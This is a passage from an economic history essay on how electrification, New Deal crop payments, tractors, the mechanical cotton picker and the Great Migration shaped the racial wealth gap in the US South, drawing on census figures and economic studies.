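The 1940 census, the first to cover home lighting, found electric lights in 78.7 per cent of occupied homes, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. By 1950, the figure for all homes was 94 per cent. Electrification spread much faster on farms. About 31 per cent of farm homes had electricity in 1940, according to the USDA's *Farm Facilities Roads and Farm Machinery*, and 78 per cent had electric lights in 1950, according to the Census Bureau.

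These national summaries report farms and towns separately but do not separate Black and white households. The closest substitute for 1940 is radio ownership, which the Census Bureau's *Sixteenth Census of the United States 1940* (1943) reports by race. In the South, 72 per cent of white households and 30 per cent of nonwhite households had a radio. In Mississippi the figures were 63 and 16 per cent. Radio ownership is a poor measure of who had electricity, because some radios ran on batteries and some families with electric light could not afford a radio. The figures also combine towns and farms. They still show how few Black households in the South owned even the cheaper electrical goods.

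Black families' access to electricity later improved partly because many moved to places that already had it. Franklin reports that the number of nonwhite farm households fell by 36 per cent between 1940 and 1950, compared with 13 per cent for white farm households. Most who left settled in towns and cities, where nearly 99 per cent of homes had electric lights by 1950. A sharecropping family that moved from an unwired cabin to a rented flat in Memphis or Chicago gained electricity but owned nothing that electricity had made more valuable. In 1950 nearly two-thirds of nonwhite nonfarm households rented, compared with 45 per cent of white ones.

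### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The federal government produced the electricity itself in one large part of the South. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop a poor region of 163 counties, centred on Tennessee, by building dams, roads and a shipping canal. The TVA sold most of its power cheaply to town utilities and cooperatives in the region.

*Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compared the TVA counties with similar counties in regions where Congress had considered creating such authorities but never did. Between 1930 and 1960, farm and manufacturing employment both grew faster in the TVA counties. The farming gains had disappeared by 2000, after federal subsidies ended, but manufacturing employment kept growing faster than in the comparison counties. Incomes in the region rose because factories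 paid better than farms.

Kline and Moretti's estimates cover the whole programme, including the roads and the canal. Kitchens (2014) studied only the authority's electricity and found no significant effect on productivity in farming or manufacturing. Both results can hold if most of the gains came from the other investments or from the programme as a whole. Either way, the region was already whiter than the South as a whole. Even if Black and white residents of each county had shared the gains equally, Black Southerners would have received a smaller share than if the same money had been spent across the whole South.

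The evidence on hiring suggests that Black residents did not share equally in the benefits. Harris and Van Leeuwen, in *The Socioeconomic Effects of Forced Displacement*, summarise research by Walker, who used the authority's records and oral histories and found a policy of segregation and discrimination that kept Black residents from benefiting directly from its jobs and training. Jones (2016), in *Power for the public good*, argues that the discriminatory framework in which the authority worked also systematically excluded some groups from access to electricity.

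The dams also flooded farmland and forced about 15,000 families to move. The authority offered landowners the market price for their land, which they could use to buy another farm. Most of the displaced families were tenants, who received help finding another home but no compensation for having to move.

Harris and Van Leeuwen transcribed the authority's files on more than 6,000 displaced families in Alabama and traced as many as they could in the censuses. They compared these families with people in the same counties whose homes were not flooded. Displacement made Black men 17.7 per cent more likely to be working or looking for work, and white men 10 per cent more likely. But many of the new jobs were poor. The share in unskilled work outside farming rose by 12 percentage points among Black men and 5.3 points among white men. Rents rose by about 25 per cent for displaced families who did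 not live on farms.

However, displaced Black families became about 7 per cent less likely to rent their homes, while white families saw almost no change, so some Black families may have become owners. This finding is tentative because Harris and Van Leeuwen could follow only a minority of the displaced families to 1940. The people they could trace back through earlier censuses were also more often white, literate and property-owning than those they could not, so the results may not hold for the poorest tenants.

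### After nearly every home had power

Almost every American household now has electricity, so the racial gap in basic access has nearly closed. But the years without it still set families back. In the Mississippi sample, farms connected in 1940 used 409 kilowatt-hours in the following year and 1,918 in 1949, as families gradually bought appliances and learned what they could do. A family connected in 1949 was only beginning that process.

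Universal connection did not bring equal prices either. *The historical–geographical construction of power* (Harrison, 2013) compares monthly bills for 1,000 kilowatt-hours in neighbouring parts of eastern North Carolina. The bill was $180 in the small town of Hobgood, $140 in nearby Rocky Mount and about $114 in the surrounding countryside served by a cooperative. The two towns run their own electricity systems and took on heavy debts for a share in a nuclear power station. Harrison does not break these bills down by race. But many Black farm workers who lost their places on farms moved into the region's towns, so some of them left the area with the cheapest power just as electricity was becoming available there.

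The gains in land values lasted longer than the gap in access to electricity. A tenant whose home was connected later got electric light but no share of the increase in the farm's price. Black landowners gained when a line reached them, if they still owned their land. Because white families owned far more of the land, the racial wealth gap in dollars became wider than it would otherwise have been.

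The effect on the white-to-Black wealth ratio depends on how much of each group's wealth was in land, not on how many landowners each group had. In the invented example from the first section, white households have wealth of 600 and Black households have 100. If electricity adds 5 per cent to the value of land, and land makes up half of white wealth and a fifth of Black wealth, the ratio rises from 6.00 to 6.09. If land makes up half of both, the ratio stays at 6.00. If white families hold half their wealth in land but Black families hold 70 per cent, as is possible in a group with few shares or savings, the ratio falls to 5.94. Even the rise to 6.09 is small, and it happens only once. If planners sent lines to white-owned land first, the ratio would have been higher until the lines reached Black-owned land, and any Black family that sold its farm before then would have missed the gain permanently.

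## Tractors, New Deal payments and the removal of tenants in the 1930s

Many Black tenants lost their places on Southern cotton farms in the 1930s, often before an electric line reached them. Tractors were spreading at the time, and in 1933 the federal government began paying landowners to grow less cotton as part of the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform. The payments gave landowners both a reason to remove tenants and money for tractors, so the effects of the payments and the tractors are hard to separate.

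Owners of large cotton farms divided much of their land into plots for families to work. Fligstein (1983), in *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites*, describes the usual terms. A sharecropper worked 20 to 30 acres under close supervision and supplied the labour and half the fertiliser. The landlord supplied the house, mules, tools and seed, and they split the crop equally at the end of the year. A share tenant owned the mules and tools, worked without daily supervision and kept two-thirds or three-quarters of the crop. A cash tenant also owned the mules and tools but paid a fixed rent. Wage labourers ranked below all three groups.

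Families lived on credit until the harvest. A merchant or the landlord advanced food and supplies, and in return had first claim on the cotton. In most Deep South states, the law treated a sharecropper as the landlord's employee (Whatley 1983, *Labor for the Picking*). The landlord owned the crop, and the sharecropper's half was legally a kind of wage.

### Why planters kept tenants all year

Cotton needed ploughing in spring, hoeing in summer and a lot of hand labour for picking in autumn. Tractors could do the ploughing but not the picking, and mechanical pickers did not spread until after the Second World War. Whatley argues that the need for hand pickers had kept tractors off the plantations.

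According to Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen's *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s* (2005), planters away from the cities struggled to hire enough pickers for wages. Sharecroppers had a strong reason to stay until the picking was over because they were paid a share of the crop. Once a planter had enough families to pick the cotton, those families could also do the ploughing at no extra cost.

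Suppose a farm needs four people for ploughing and ten for picking, so the planter takes on five families with two workers each. A tractor that cuts the ploughing crew to one saves almost nothing, because all ten workers are still needed for picking and the families still receive half the crop. If the planter can hire pickers by the day, most of the families are not needed for the rest of the year, and the tractor starts to save money. A smaller cotton crop has a similar effect because it needs fewer pickers.

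Fligstein gives another reason for the shortage of tractors. Landlords had little cash, and they made money by selling supplies to their tenants on credit, so tenants were more profitable than machines. Both explanations could be true. Historians have not settled how much sharecropping held back Southern farming, and *Southern Tenancy, Machines, and Production Scale* (1999) still described the question as unanswered.

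### Paying landowners to plant less

By 1932 cotton sold for 6 cents a pound, and even planters and merchants faced ruin. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 was meant to raise the price by reducing the supply. Farmers who agreed to take land out of cotton received a payment based on a national rate and the land's past yield. Joining was voluntary, but a heavy tax on cotton grown above set limits made refusing expensive. By 1935 the contracts covered 94 per cent of the eligible cotton acreage, according to Fishback and colleagues.

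Cash tenants were entitled to the whole payment for the land they rented, while share tenants and sharecroppers were entitled to part of it. The early contracts entitled sharecroppers to only about 11 per cent, even though they took half of the crop. The government sent the money to the landlord, who was supposed to pass on the tenants' part and keep the normal number of tenants.

Many landlords kept their tenants' money. Tenants who thought they had been cheated could complain to a county committee, but these committees usually consisted of the local farm agent and other planters, and tenants of either race had no place on them, as Holley notes in *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program*. Even these committees found many of the complaints justified, according to *An American Dilemma*.

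Some officials in Washington tried to enforce a rule that would have stopped landlords from removing tenants. In 1935 the head of the programme, Chester Davis, threatened to resign unless the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, forced these officials out. Wallace agreed, which Fligstein attributes to Roosevelt's need for the support of Southern senators.

The terms for tenants later improved. The Supreme Court struck down the act in January 1936, and within seven weeks Congress passed a similar programme that raised a sharecropper's part of the payment to a quarter. By the early 1940s tenants were entitled to about the same share of the payment as they received of the crop, and the government paid them directly. The average payment to a plantation tenant rose from $11 in 1934 to $27 in 1937, almost a tenth of a typical tenant family's cash income.

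But the better terms for sharecroppers made it more profitable to have no tenants, because wage labourers had no right to a share of the payments. On a plot that earned $100 a year in government payments, a landlord who replaced a sharecropper with wage labour kept an extra $11 under the early contracts, $25 under the 1936 rules and $50 once the sharecropper's share reached half. Myrdal thought this might be the main reason most of the tenants who left did so after 1935, even though farmers had made most of the cuts in cotton acreage before then. Planters may also have waited because they expected the programme to be temporary, and federal relief helped some of them keep tenants through the slack months.

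### How many tenants left

Between 1930 and 1940, the number of Black tenants in the South fell by 192,000, or 27 per cent, while the number of white tenants fell by 150,000, or 14 per cent, according to the census figures in *An American Dilemma*.

| Southern tenants, in thousands | 1930 | 1935 | 1940 | Change, 1930–1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black sharecroppers | 393 | 368 | 299 | −24% |
| Black share and cash tenants | 306 | 261 | 208 | −32% |
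| All Black tenants | 699 | 629 | 507 | −27% |
| White sharecroppers | 383 | 348 | 242 | −37% |
| White share and cash tenants | 709 | 854 | 700 | −1% |
| All white tenants | 1,092 | 1,202 | 942 | −14% |

The number of white sharecroppers fell faster than the number of Black sharecroppers. The racial difference in the totals comes from share and cash tenants, who owned mules and tools. Their number fell by almost a third among Black farmers and hardly changed among white farmers.

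The figures for the whole decade also greatly understate the loss of white tenants. Their number grew until 1935, almost entirely outside the cotton regions, as people took up farming during the Depression. It then fell by 22 per cent in five years, slightly more than the 19 per cent fall among Black tenants.

Losing tenancies still hurt Black farming more overall, because about four in five Black farmers were tenants in 1930, compared with just under half of white farmers. The fall in the number of Black tenants over the decade equalled 22 per cent of all Black farmers in 1930, while the fall in white tenants equalled 6 per cent of all white farmers.

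Census totals do not track individuals, so a fall in the number of share tenants can reflect tenants becoming sharecroppers as well as tenants leaving farming. Fishback and colleagues describe research by Alston and Ferrie on a group of plantations in Jefferson County, Arkansas, between 1930 and 1937. Tenants there tended to drop to sharecropping, sharecroppers mostly stayed where they were, and some wage labourers became sharecroppers. If other plantations were similar, part of the fall in the number of Black share tenants came from demotion to sharecropping rather than eviction. Many other former tenants stayed on the land as wage labourers.

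### Payments or machines

The number of tractors on Southern farms rose from 146,000 in 1930 to 271,000 in 1940. By then more than half were in Texas and Oklahoma, where relatively few Black farmers lived. In the rest of the South the number rose from 83,000 to 127,000, and Myrdal judged that mechanisation had not yet been important there.

Planters who used machines could nevertheless remove many families. *An American Dilemma* cites an estimate that replacing mules with four-row tractors on a Mississippi Delta plantation with 750 acres of crops would reduce the number of families from 40 to 24. Some of the 24 would stay mainly to hoe and pick, so a planter who could truck in pickers might keep even fewer.

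Fligstein compared 741 cotton-growing counties in nine states. In the average county, the number of Black tenants fell by 33 per cent over the decade and the number of white tenants by 12 per cent. Counties that received more money in 1934 cut cotton acreage more, and counties that cut more acreage lost more tenants. In a rough calculation that multiplies Fligstein's estimates by the average changes, the average cut in cotton acreage is associated with a fall of about 15 percentage points in Black tenants and 14 points in white tenants. The average rise in tractors, about 130 per cent, is associated with a further fall of only 3 points in Black tenants and no detectable change in white tenants.

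Those estimates probably overstate the effect of the payments. Fligstein measured the total dollars each county received, so the figure partly reflects how much cotton the county grew. Counties that depended heavily on cotton would have suffered from the fall in cotton prices under any policy. Myrdal also considered the programme the main direct cause, but conceded that even without it, low prices would eventually have forced severe cuts in production and employment.

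Depew, Fishback and Rhode (2013), in *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South*, found that the programme played a significant role in displacing Black and white sharecroppers, and also Black managing tenants, who ran their own plots. They did not report the same for white managing tenants, which is consistent with the census figures. Black tenants had almost no legal power, so landlords may have found it easier to break the rule against removing them.

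It is less clear that the payments led farmers to buy tractors. Fishback and colleagues studied 3,018 counties across the country. They used factors such as a county's location and its representation on congressional committees to isolate differences in federal spending that did not result from local farming conditions. An extra dollar of crop payments per farm resident raised tractor growth over the decade by about 0.12 per cent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Arkansas received about $45 in crop payments per farm resident, which would imply only about 5 per cent more tractors. An extra dollar of federal farm loans raised tractor growth by 0.47 per cent. Cheaper credit therefore seems to have done more than the payments to spread tractors.

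The economist Lee Alston has questioned whether landlords needed to remove tenants to get the payments. Sharecroppers had few alternatives during the Depression, so a landlord could make them sign over their payments or accept a smaller share of the crop. Alston argues that better tractors did more to weaken tenancy, because they made wage labourers easier to supervise. Sharecropping survived in Jefferson County, which fits his argument. His argument is harder to reconcile with the loss of 235,000 sharecroppers across the South, especially as most of that loss came after tenants' rights to the payments had improved.

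### White tenants under the same rules

Some observers at the time saw that the programme was also harming poor white farmers. In a 1935 article in *Opportunity*, the National Urban League's magazine, the Black journalist E. E. Lewis argued that racial prejudice hurt white sharecroppers as much as Black ones to the extent that it prevented changes to the programme, according to the summary in Teaching American History's *Black Cotton Farmers and the AAA*.

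In *Racial Orders, Congress, and the Agricultural Welfare State, 1865–1940* (2011), Johnson traces the problem to how Congress had organised earlier farm programmes. White Southern politicians had insisted on local control, largely to limit what Black farmers received. By the 1930s, large landowners could use the same local bodies against poor farmers of any race, and Johnson concludes that this harmed many more white and other non-Black farmers than Black ones. Fishback, Haines and Kantor found that the crop payments were associated with higher infant mortality among both Black and white Southerners.

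This evidence makes it hard to describe the removals simply as discrimination against Black tenants. Landlords had the same financial reason to remove white sharecroppers, and they removed them at a higher rate. Race mattered more for which families were tenants and for what they could do after they were removed. *An American Dilemma* reports that employers usually preferred white tractor drivers because they considered driving responsible work that deserved a white man's pay. Yet some planters acknowledged that sharecroppers had become good mechanics by keeping old Fords running.

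### What tenants lost and owners gained

Sharecroppers had little property to lose, but they lost their housing, credit for the year and a claim on half of a crop. Share and cash tenants could lose much more, because they owned mules, tools and feed. A mule costs money to keep and earns nothing without land to plough, so a family that lost its tenancy probably had to sell, perhaps at a low price if neighbours were selling too. Whatley suggests that share tenants could also use such property as security for their yearly loans. Selling it would have made it harder to start again elsewhere.

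Landowners received most of the payments and benefited from higher cotton prices. In nine south-eastern states, the payments came to about $170 million in 1940, equal to more than a quarter of the rise in farm cash income since 1932. Fishback and colleagues cite an estimate that federal farm loans, the crop payments and state limits on foreclosure together saved between 28,000 and 120,000 farms from failure. Avoiding foreclosure protected owners' wealth as well as their income, because a foreclosed owner could lose everything already paid towards the farm.

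The payments probably raised the price of land as well. Whatley argues that the programme increased the value of rights to land without giving tenants a secure share in those rights. At a 5 per cent return, a permanent payment of $100 a year would add $1,000 to a farm's price if the owner had to give half to a sharecropper, and $2,000 if the owner kept it all. Buyers would have offered less because Congress or the courts could end the payments at any time.

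Black landowners shared in these gains. Myrdal thought they probably received about as much as white farmers in similar economic positions, even though they had little say in how local committees allotted acreage and payments. But the gains in land value, like those from electric lines, would have widened the wealth gap in dollars. Black farmers also lost far more of the tenancies that came with mules and tools. Those losses would have widened the gap further and raised the white-to-Black wealth ratio, though no study gives their total value.

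The wealth ratio is a poor measure of the harm done to sharecroppers because they had so little wealth. A family evicted from its plot might have had almost the same net worth a year later, but any future savings had to come from seasonal wages.

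## The mechanical cotton picker and migration from the South, 1945 to 1970

Most of the sharecroppers and labourers still on Southern plantations in 1940 were there to pick cotton, because nobody yet sold a machine that could do it well. Faulk (1946), in *Hand-picking cotton*, a captioned photograph from Stoneville, Mississippi, puts the labour needed for an acre of cotton at 73 hours, including 50 for picking. By the late 1960s machines picked about 90 per cent of the American crop. Black Southerners were leaving in large numbers over the same years. Yang (2024), in *Time to Accumulate*, says about six million Black people left the South between 1910 and 1970, in what is known as the Great Migration. Migration was much heavier after 1940 than before.

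Economists disagree about whether the mechanical cotton picker drove workers out or planters bought it because workers were already leaving. The answer matters for the wealth gap because a worker who leaves for a better job will probably gain from the move, while one who loses work and housing together may have to take whatever is available.

### What the machine did and what it cost

On 2 October 1944, several hundred people came to the Hopson plantation near Clarksdale, Mississippi, to watch eight experimental cotton pickers built by International Harvester. According to WKNO's *International Harvester cotton picker* (2014), the machines harvested 62 bales in a day. A skilled worker could pick about 20 pounds of cotton an hour, while one machine could pick up to 1,000. Wet, barbed spindles turned as they passed through the plants, catching the cotton and pulling it from the open bolls.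 The government had refused the company permission to build a factory during the war, so commercial production began only in April 1948.

*Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) compares the full cost of picking cotton by machine and by hand. The machine costs include the cotton left in the field and the lower price of a dirtier crop. The hand costs include wages and the food, housing and transport that growers provided. The table gives costs in cents per pound of cleaned cotton, at 1960 prices. The dates come from *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008).

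| Region | Machine and hand cost, 1949 | Machine and hand cost, 1964 | Year machines reached 10% of the crop | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West (Arizona, California, New Mexico) | 6.9 and 13.1 | 3.3 and 10.5 | 1951 | 11 |
| Delta states (Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri) | 9.4 and 11.8 | 5.6 and 7.7 | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast (Alabama, Georgia, the Carolinas, Tennessee) | 11.1 and 10.7 | 8.0 and 8.5 | 1960 | 9 |

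The West had large, flat fields and little rain at harvest time, so a machine could work about four times as many hours in a season there as in the South. In the Southeast, machine picking cost about as much as hand picking throughout the 1950s.

The Delta states are harder to explain, because machines were already cheaper there in 1949 but didn't harvest most of the crop until the 1960s. Weeds were a large part of the reason. The mechanical picker worked well only in clean, dry fields, and until the late 1950s the best way to thin and weed cotton was with a hoe. This discouraged planters from using the machine, since a planter who sent families away in the autumn might have nobody to weed in the summer. The need for hand pickers had discouraged planters from using tractors in the 1930s in a similar way. The Hopson plantation picked its whole crop by machine from 1944, but Lee Wilson and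 Company, with 50,000 acres in Arkansas, didn't start using machines to pick cotton until the late 1950s.

Some historians have blamed the South's slow start with the mechanical picker on its social institutions, such as poor schools and the planters' custom of looking after workers in return for loyalty. Heinicke and Grove doubt this because the Delta states and the Southeast had similar institutions, yet the Southeast lagged further behind the Delta than the Delta did behind the West.

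### Pushed out or pulled away

Planters in the Mississippi Delta repeatedly told Pedersen and Raper (1954) that machines had displaced nobody. For *The Cotton Plantation in Transition*, the two studied one plantation that relied on tractors and another that still relied on mules. Between 1930 and 1951, the number of occupied workers' houses fell by 34 per cent on the tractor plantation and by 37 per cent on the mule plantation. A day's pay had risen from a dollar to four dollars or more in under fifteen years, much faster than prices, and planters still couldn't find enough workers at busy times.

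This comparison suggests that workers left of their own accord, but it is a weak test of the picker's effect because most of the mule plantation's losses came in the 1930s, before anyone could buy a picker. Some workers also remembered events differently from the planters. Mae Bertha Carter, whom Grove and Heinicke quote, recalled the arrival of the machines as "the time we was told to leave the farm".

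Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, made the first statistical case for the planters' side. They estimated that higher wages outside farming caused 79 per cent of the fall in hand picking and that cheaper machines caused 21 per cent. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, used a similar method and attributed 60 per cent to wages and 40 per cent to machines. Holley argues that labourers left the Delta before the machines came, and that the machines allowed cotton growing to continue there.

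Between 1949 and 1964, the rate for picking cotton fell by 31 per cent after inflation, about twice as much as the price of cotton did. This is the main difficulty for the argument that pickers left mostly for better jobs elsewhere, because growers should have had to pay more if workers were leaving faster than they could be replaced. A fall in both employment and pay suggests that demand for pickers was shrinking faster than the supply. Better jobs could still have drawn many people away, but they can't have been the larger cause over those years.

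Grove and Heinicke tried to measure each cause separately, using yearly figures for twelve states from 1949 to 1964. No records exist of the hours that people spent picking, so they used the amount of cotton picked by hand. In their model, growers' demand for pickers depends on wages, machine costs, cotton prices, yields and federal limits on planting. The supply of pickers depends on what the harvest pays and on factory wages, both in the state and in the Northern or Western state to which most of its migrants went. In simplified form, the change in hand picking is

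$$\Delta Q = \frac{b\,\Delta D + a\,\Delta S}{a+b}$$

ΔD and ΔS are the percentage changes in the labour growers want and the labour workers offer, respectively, at a given wage. The letters a and b show how strongly growers and workers, respectively, respond to a 1 per cent change in the wage.

Machine costs fell by about 4.1 per cent a year, which reduced growers' demand for pickers by about 6.6 per cent a year. In the version of the model that best matches the economists' other estimates, a is only 0.03 and b is 0.19, so almost nine-tenths of that drop in demand becomes a drop in hand picking. Cheaper machines therefore reduce hand picking by 5.7 per cent a year, or 47 per cent of its total yearly decline of 12.3 per cent.

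The answer changes a great deal if a is larger. Peterson and Kislev assumed that higher yields attract more workers but do not increase growers' demand for them. Grove and Heinicke question this assumption, since a heavier crop needs more picking. When they adopt it for comparison, a rises to 0.72, and only about a fifth of the drop in demand carries through to hand picking. Cheaper machines then explain 10 per cent of the decline, and wages outside farming explain 26 per cent. *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization* (Heinicke and Grove 2005) repeats the exercise for nine Southern states alone.

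| Share of the decline in hand picking due to | Twelve states, main version | Twelve states, Peterson and Kislev's assumption | Nine Southern states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper machines | 47% | 10% | 41% |
| Lower cotton prices | 3% | 4% | 24% |
| Higher wages outside farming | 4% | 26% | 11% |

The columns do not add up to 100 because rising yields increased the need for pickers, other causes reduced it, and some of the decline remains unexplained. In other versions of the calculation, the machines' share is as high as 65 per cent. The estimates for wages outside farming are the least reliable because those wages were highest in the states with the highest yields, so the effects of wages and yields are hard to separate. The model may therefore understate how many people left for better jobs.

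The federal Soil Bank programme also reduced the need for pickers. From 1956 to 1958, and again in 1964, it paid growers to take land out of cotton. In 1958 they withdrew 4.9 million acres, equal to 29 per cent of the area planted two years earlier. Southern growers used about 16 per cent less hand labour in the Soil Bank years than in other years. As in the 1930s, the government paid people who controlled land to grow less cotton, although other people earned their living by picking it.

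The federal government also promoted mechanization. In 1946 Congress doubled funding for agricultural research, some of which went into the chemicals and plant varieties that made machine picking practical. Proposals to retrain displaced farm workers or help them move failed.

### How much of the migration the picker explains

Some workers who stopped picking cotton found other work nearby or moved to small towns instead of going north. Parts of the old cotton belt still have some of the worst rural poverty in the country. In a separate study of migration, which Grove and Heinicke cite, Heinicke attributes at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s to the picker alone.

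The timing of the machine's spread makes a low figure plausible. In Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina, machines picked less than a tenth of the cotton until 1960 or 1961. Most people who left those states in the 1940s and 1950s went before the picker arrived, although some may have left because they expected it. *Second Emancipation*, Heinicke's (2002) review of Holley's book, reports that only 31 per cent of Black workers in the South were in farming in 1950. A machine for harvesting one crop could directly displace only some of those farm workers.

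### When the workers left first

If labour shortages led planters to mechanise, then places that lost workers for an unrelated reason should have mechanised faster afterwards. The Mississippi flood of 1927 provides a test. Levees broke in 145 places and water covered 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross put almost half of the Black population in the flooded areas of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas into camps that local planters in effect controlled. Guards forced many Black men to work on the levees and beat those who tried to leave. Planters had long offered Black workers protection from violence as a reason to stay, but few believed them after the camps.

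Hornbeck and Naidu (2012), in *When the Levee Breaks*, followed 163 cotton counties from 1900 to 1970 and compared those flooded in 1927 with others in the same state. The two groups had been changing in similar ways before the flood. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it did not recover in the next forty years. Black residents of flooded counties were about 14 percentage points more likely to leave their county during the 1920s, and 7 points more likely to leave the South. White residents were no more likely to leave than white people elsewhere.

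Planters in the flooded counties at first replaced some of the missing workers with extra mules and horses. By 1940 they also owned substantially more machinery than planters in comparable counties, and the difference kept growing until 1970. Their farms also became larger, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, when the cotton picker was available. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which did not flood, changed little in these ways. This is strong evidence that losing workers can cause mechanisation, although most of these workers had left two decades before the picker went on sale.

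Hornbeck and Naidu also looked at land prices. The price per acre of farmland in flooded counties did not rise soon after the flood, and may have fallen. It should have risen if planters had expected to profit from replacing workers with machines. They conclude that landowners had been benefiting from cheap Black labour and had good financial reasons for trying to stop people from leaving. The departure of Black workers may therefore have reduced the value of some white-owned land, at least for a time.

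Yang applied a similar test to the much larger migration of 1940 to 1970. Migrants tended to follow earlier migrants from the same place, so a Southern county whose people had gone to Detroit before 1940 was more exposed to later job growth in Detroit than a county whose people had gone elsewhere. Yang used these connections to isolate departures caused by conditions in the North. Counties with stronger links to booming Northern destinations lost more farm labour and adopted more tractors, while their farm output changed relatively little.

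Counties with more exposure to Northern opportunities also industrialised more. Between 1970 and 2010, a county with one standard deviation more exposure, a fairly large difference, had about 8 per cent more manufacturing jobs and 15 per cent higher total manufacturing pay than it would otherwise have had. These figures combine Black and white workers, so they do not show whether Black families who stayed in the South got a fair share of the new jobs.

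These results are compatible with those of Grove and Heinicke. Hornbeck and Naidu, like Yang, measure what planters did after workers left, while Grove and Heinicke measure what happened to hand picking as machines became cheaper, and both processes could operate at once. The economic historian Gavin Wright, whose work they all cite, thought better jobs pulled workers off the land in the 1940s and machines pushed them off in the 1950s. This sequence fits the evidence that pay rose sharply during the war and fell after 1949.

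### The war and civil rights law

The mechanical picker had almost no effect on Black migration in the early 1940s, since growers couldn't buy one until 1948. Military service and war industries took so many people off the farms that pay for picking more than doubled after adjusting for inflation. The labor shortage made the machine more attractive to growers, so the war probably helped displace farm workers in the following decade.

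The effects of civil rights law are harder to separate from those of the picker because both came to the Southeast in the 1960s. Machines picked 10 per cent of the region's cotton in 1960 and 90 per cent at the end of the decade, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964. Black incomes there could have risen because the law opened factories to Black workers or because the worst-paid farm jobs were disappearing. The economist James Heckman, whom Grove and Heinicke cite, observed that Black workers made little progress relative to white workers within any region before 1965. Until then, they gained mainly by moving to better-paid regions. The improvement within the South after 1965 fits the timing of the law better than that of the picker, which had been spreading through the Delta since the early 1950s.

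The machine may also have made the Civil Rights Act easier to pass. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that Southern politicians opposed federal welfare programmes partly because planters wanted workers to depend on them. Once machines picked the cotton, planters had less need for a large, cheap and dependent workforce, and politicians had less reason to oppose the programmes. Grove and Heinicke extend this argument to civil rights and suggest that displacement helped Black progress in the long run. Holley goes further and calls the picker indispensable to the civil rights movement. Heinicke objects that Holley never tests this claim, and that for three decades before the picker went on sale, Black Southerners had been freeing themselves from the plantations by leaving. The political argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much later the Civil Rights Act would have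 passed without the machine.

### What migrants earned

The best evidence on individual migrants predates the picker. In *Selection and Economic Gains in the Great Migration of African Americans*, Collins and Wanamaker (2013) traced more than 5,000 men from the 1910 census to the 1930 census and compared those who left the South with those who stayed. The migrants had been somewhat better off to begin with, which could make a simple comparison misleading, but they still gained a great deal from moving. Migration accounted for a substantial part of the narrowing of the economic gap between Black and white men in those years.

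*The Great Migration in Black and White* (Collins and Wanamaker, 2015), a larger study that also covered white migrants, again found that migrants differed little from those who stayed, because people of many kinds moved. Black men were more likely than white men to choose places with manufacturing jobs and strong demand for labour, which suggests that many migrants were going towards particular opportunities. The results may not hold for a family that left in 1958 because a planter no longer wanted its labour, especially since factory jobs for people with little schooling were becoming scarcer by then.

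The later migration held down the wages of Black workers who already lived in the North. Northern employers gave Black and white workers different jobs even when they had similar schooling, so new arrivals from the South competed mainly with other Black workers. In *Competition in the Promised Land* (2009), the economist Leah Boustan estimates that without the migration that followed 1940, Black wages in the North would have been about 7 per cent higher in 1970, and white wages would have been about the same. Migrants still gained overall because wages were much higher in the North than in the South, but the gain for Black Americans as a whole was smaller than the gain for a typical migrant.

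Migrants' children and grandchildren gained less than the migrants might have hoped. Ellora Derenoncourt's *Can You Move to Opportunity?* (2022) found that northern cities that received more Black migrants between 1940 and 1970 became worse places for Black children to grow up, as measured by their later incomes. Derenoncourt attributes 27 per cent of the present gap in upward mobility between Black and white families in the North to these changes. Lasting segregation, higher crime and the cities' responses, including more spending on police, are more likely causes of the decline than the families themselves.

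### Why wealth grew more slowly than income

A sharecropping family that moved north typically arrived with little or no property and had to find housing in a segregated city. Landlords and estate agents kept Black families out of most neighbourhoods, so a growing number of people competed for a limited number of homes. *Racial Segregation in Housing Markets and the Erosion of Black Wealth*, a 2019 study by Prottoy Akbar and colleagues, matched individual addresses in Northern cities between 1930 and 1940. Rents rose by about 50 per cent on blocks that went from all white to mostly Black. The first Black families to buy on a mostly white block paid about 28 per cent more than white buyers, and their homes then lost about 10 per cent of their value as the block became mostly Black.

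Those figures come from the decade before the largest wave of migration, so the losses after 1945 may have been larger or smaller. They still show how higher pay could fail to produce wealth. For example, a family that earns $75 a week, spends $15 on rent and saves $3.75 would need another $7.50 a week, twice what it saves, if its rent rose by half. A family that buys a house with a deposit of one-fifth of the price loses half of that deposit if the house's value falls by 10 per cent.

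For the invented households in the first section, thirty years of saving lowers the white-to-Black wealth ratio from 6 to 4.29. The table shows how migration could change that result.

| Over thirty years | White-to-Black income ratio | White-to-Black wealth ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No migration, no capital gains | 2.00 | 4.29 |
| Migration raises Black income by half | 1.33 | 3.53 |
| The same rise in income, but white wealth also gains 1% a year in value and Black wealth does not | 1.33 | 4.62 |

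In the second row, half of the income gap disappears at once, yet white households still have three and a half times as much wealth as Black households a generation later. In the third row, a difference of one percentage point a year in capital gains more than cancels the benefit of the higher income. The difference could have been at least that large when Black families bought homes in neighbourhoods that were losing value while white families bought in suburbs where prices were rising.

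The picker's effect on this ratio was probably small and mostly indirect. The workers it displaced lost wages and housing, but they owned very little, so the immediate loss of Black wealth was slight. Growers who could afford the machine, most of them white, cut their costs, but cotton prices were also falling. Grove and Heinicke cite estimates that both cotton producers and consumers benefited substantially from mechanised picking, although these estimates do not divide the gains by race. For displaced workers, the effect on wealth depended mainly on what they could earn and buy where they went next.

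## Farm credit, machinery and the loss of Black-owned land

Black families who owned their farms had much more wealth to lose than sharecroppers did. In 1920 Black farmers owned about 15 million acres. By 1978 they owned 3.2 million, according to *Black Farmers and Their Farms* (Banks 1986), a study for the US Department of Agriculture.

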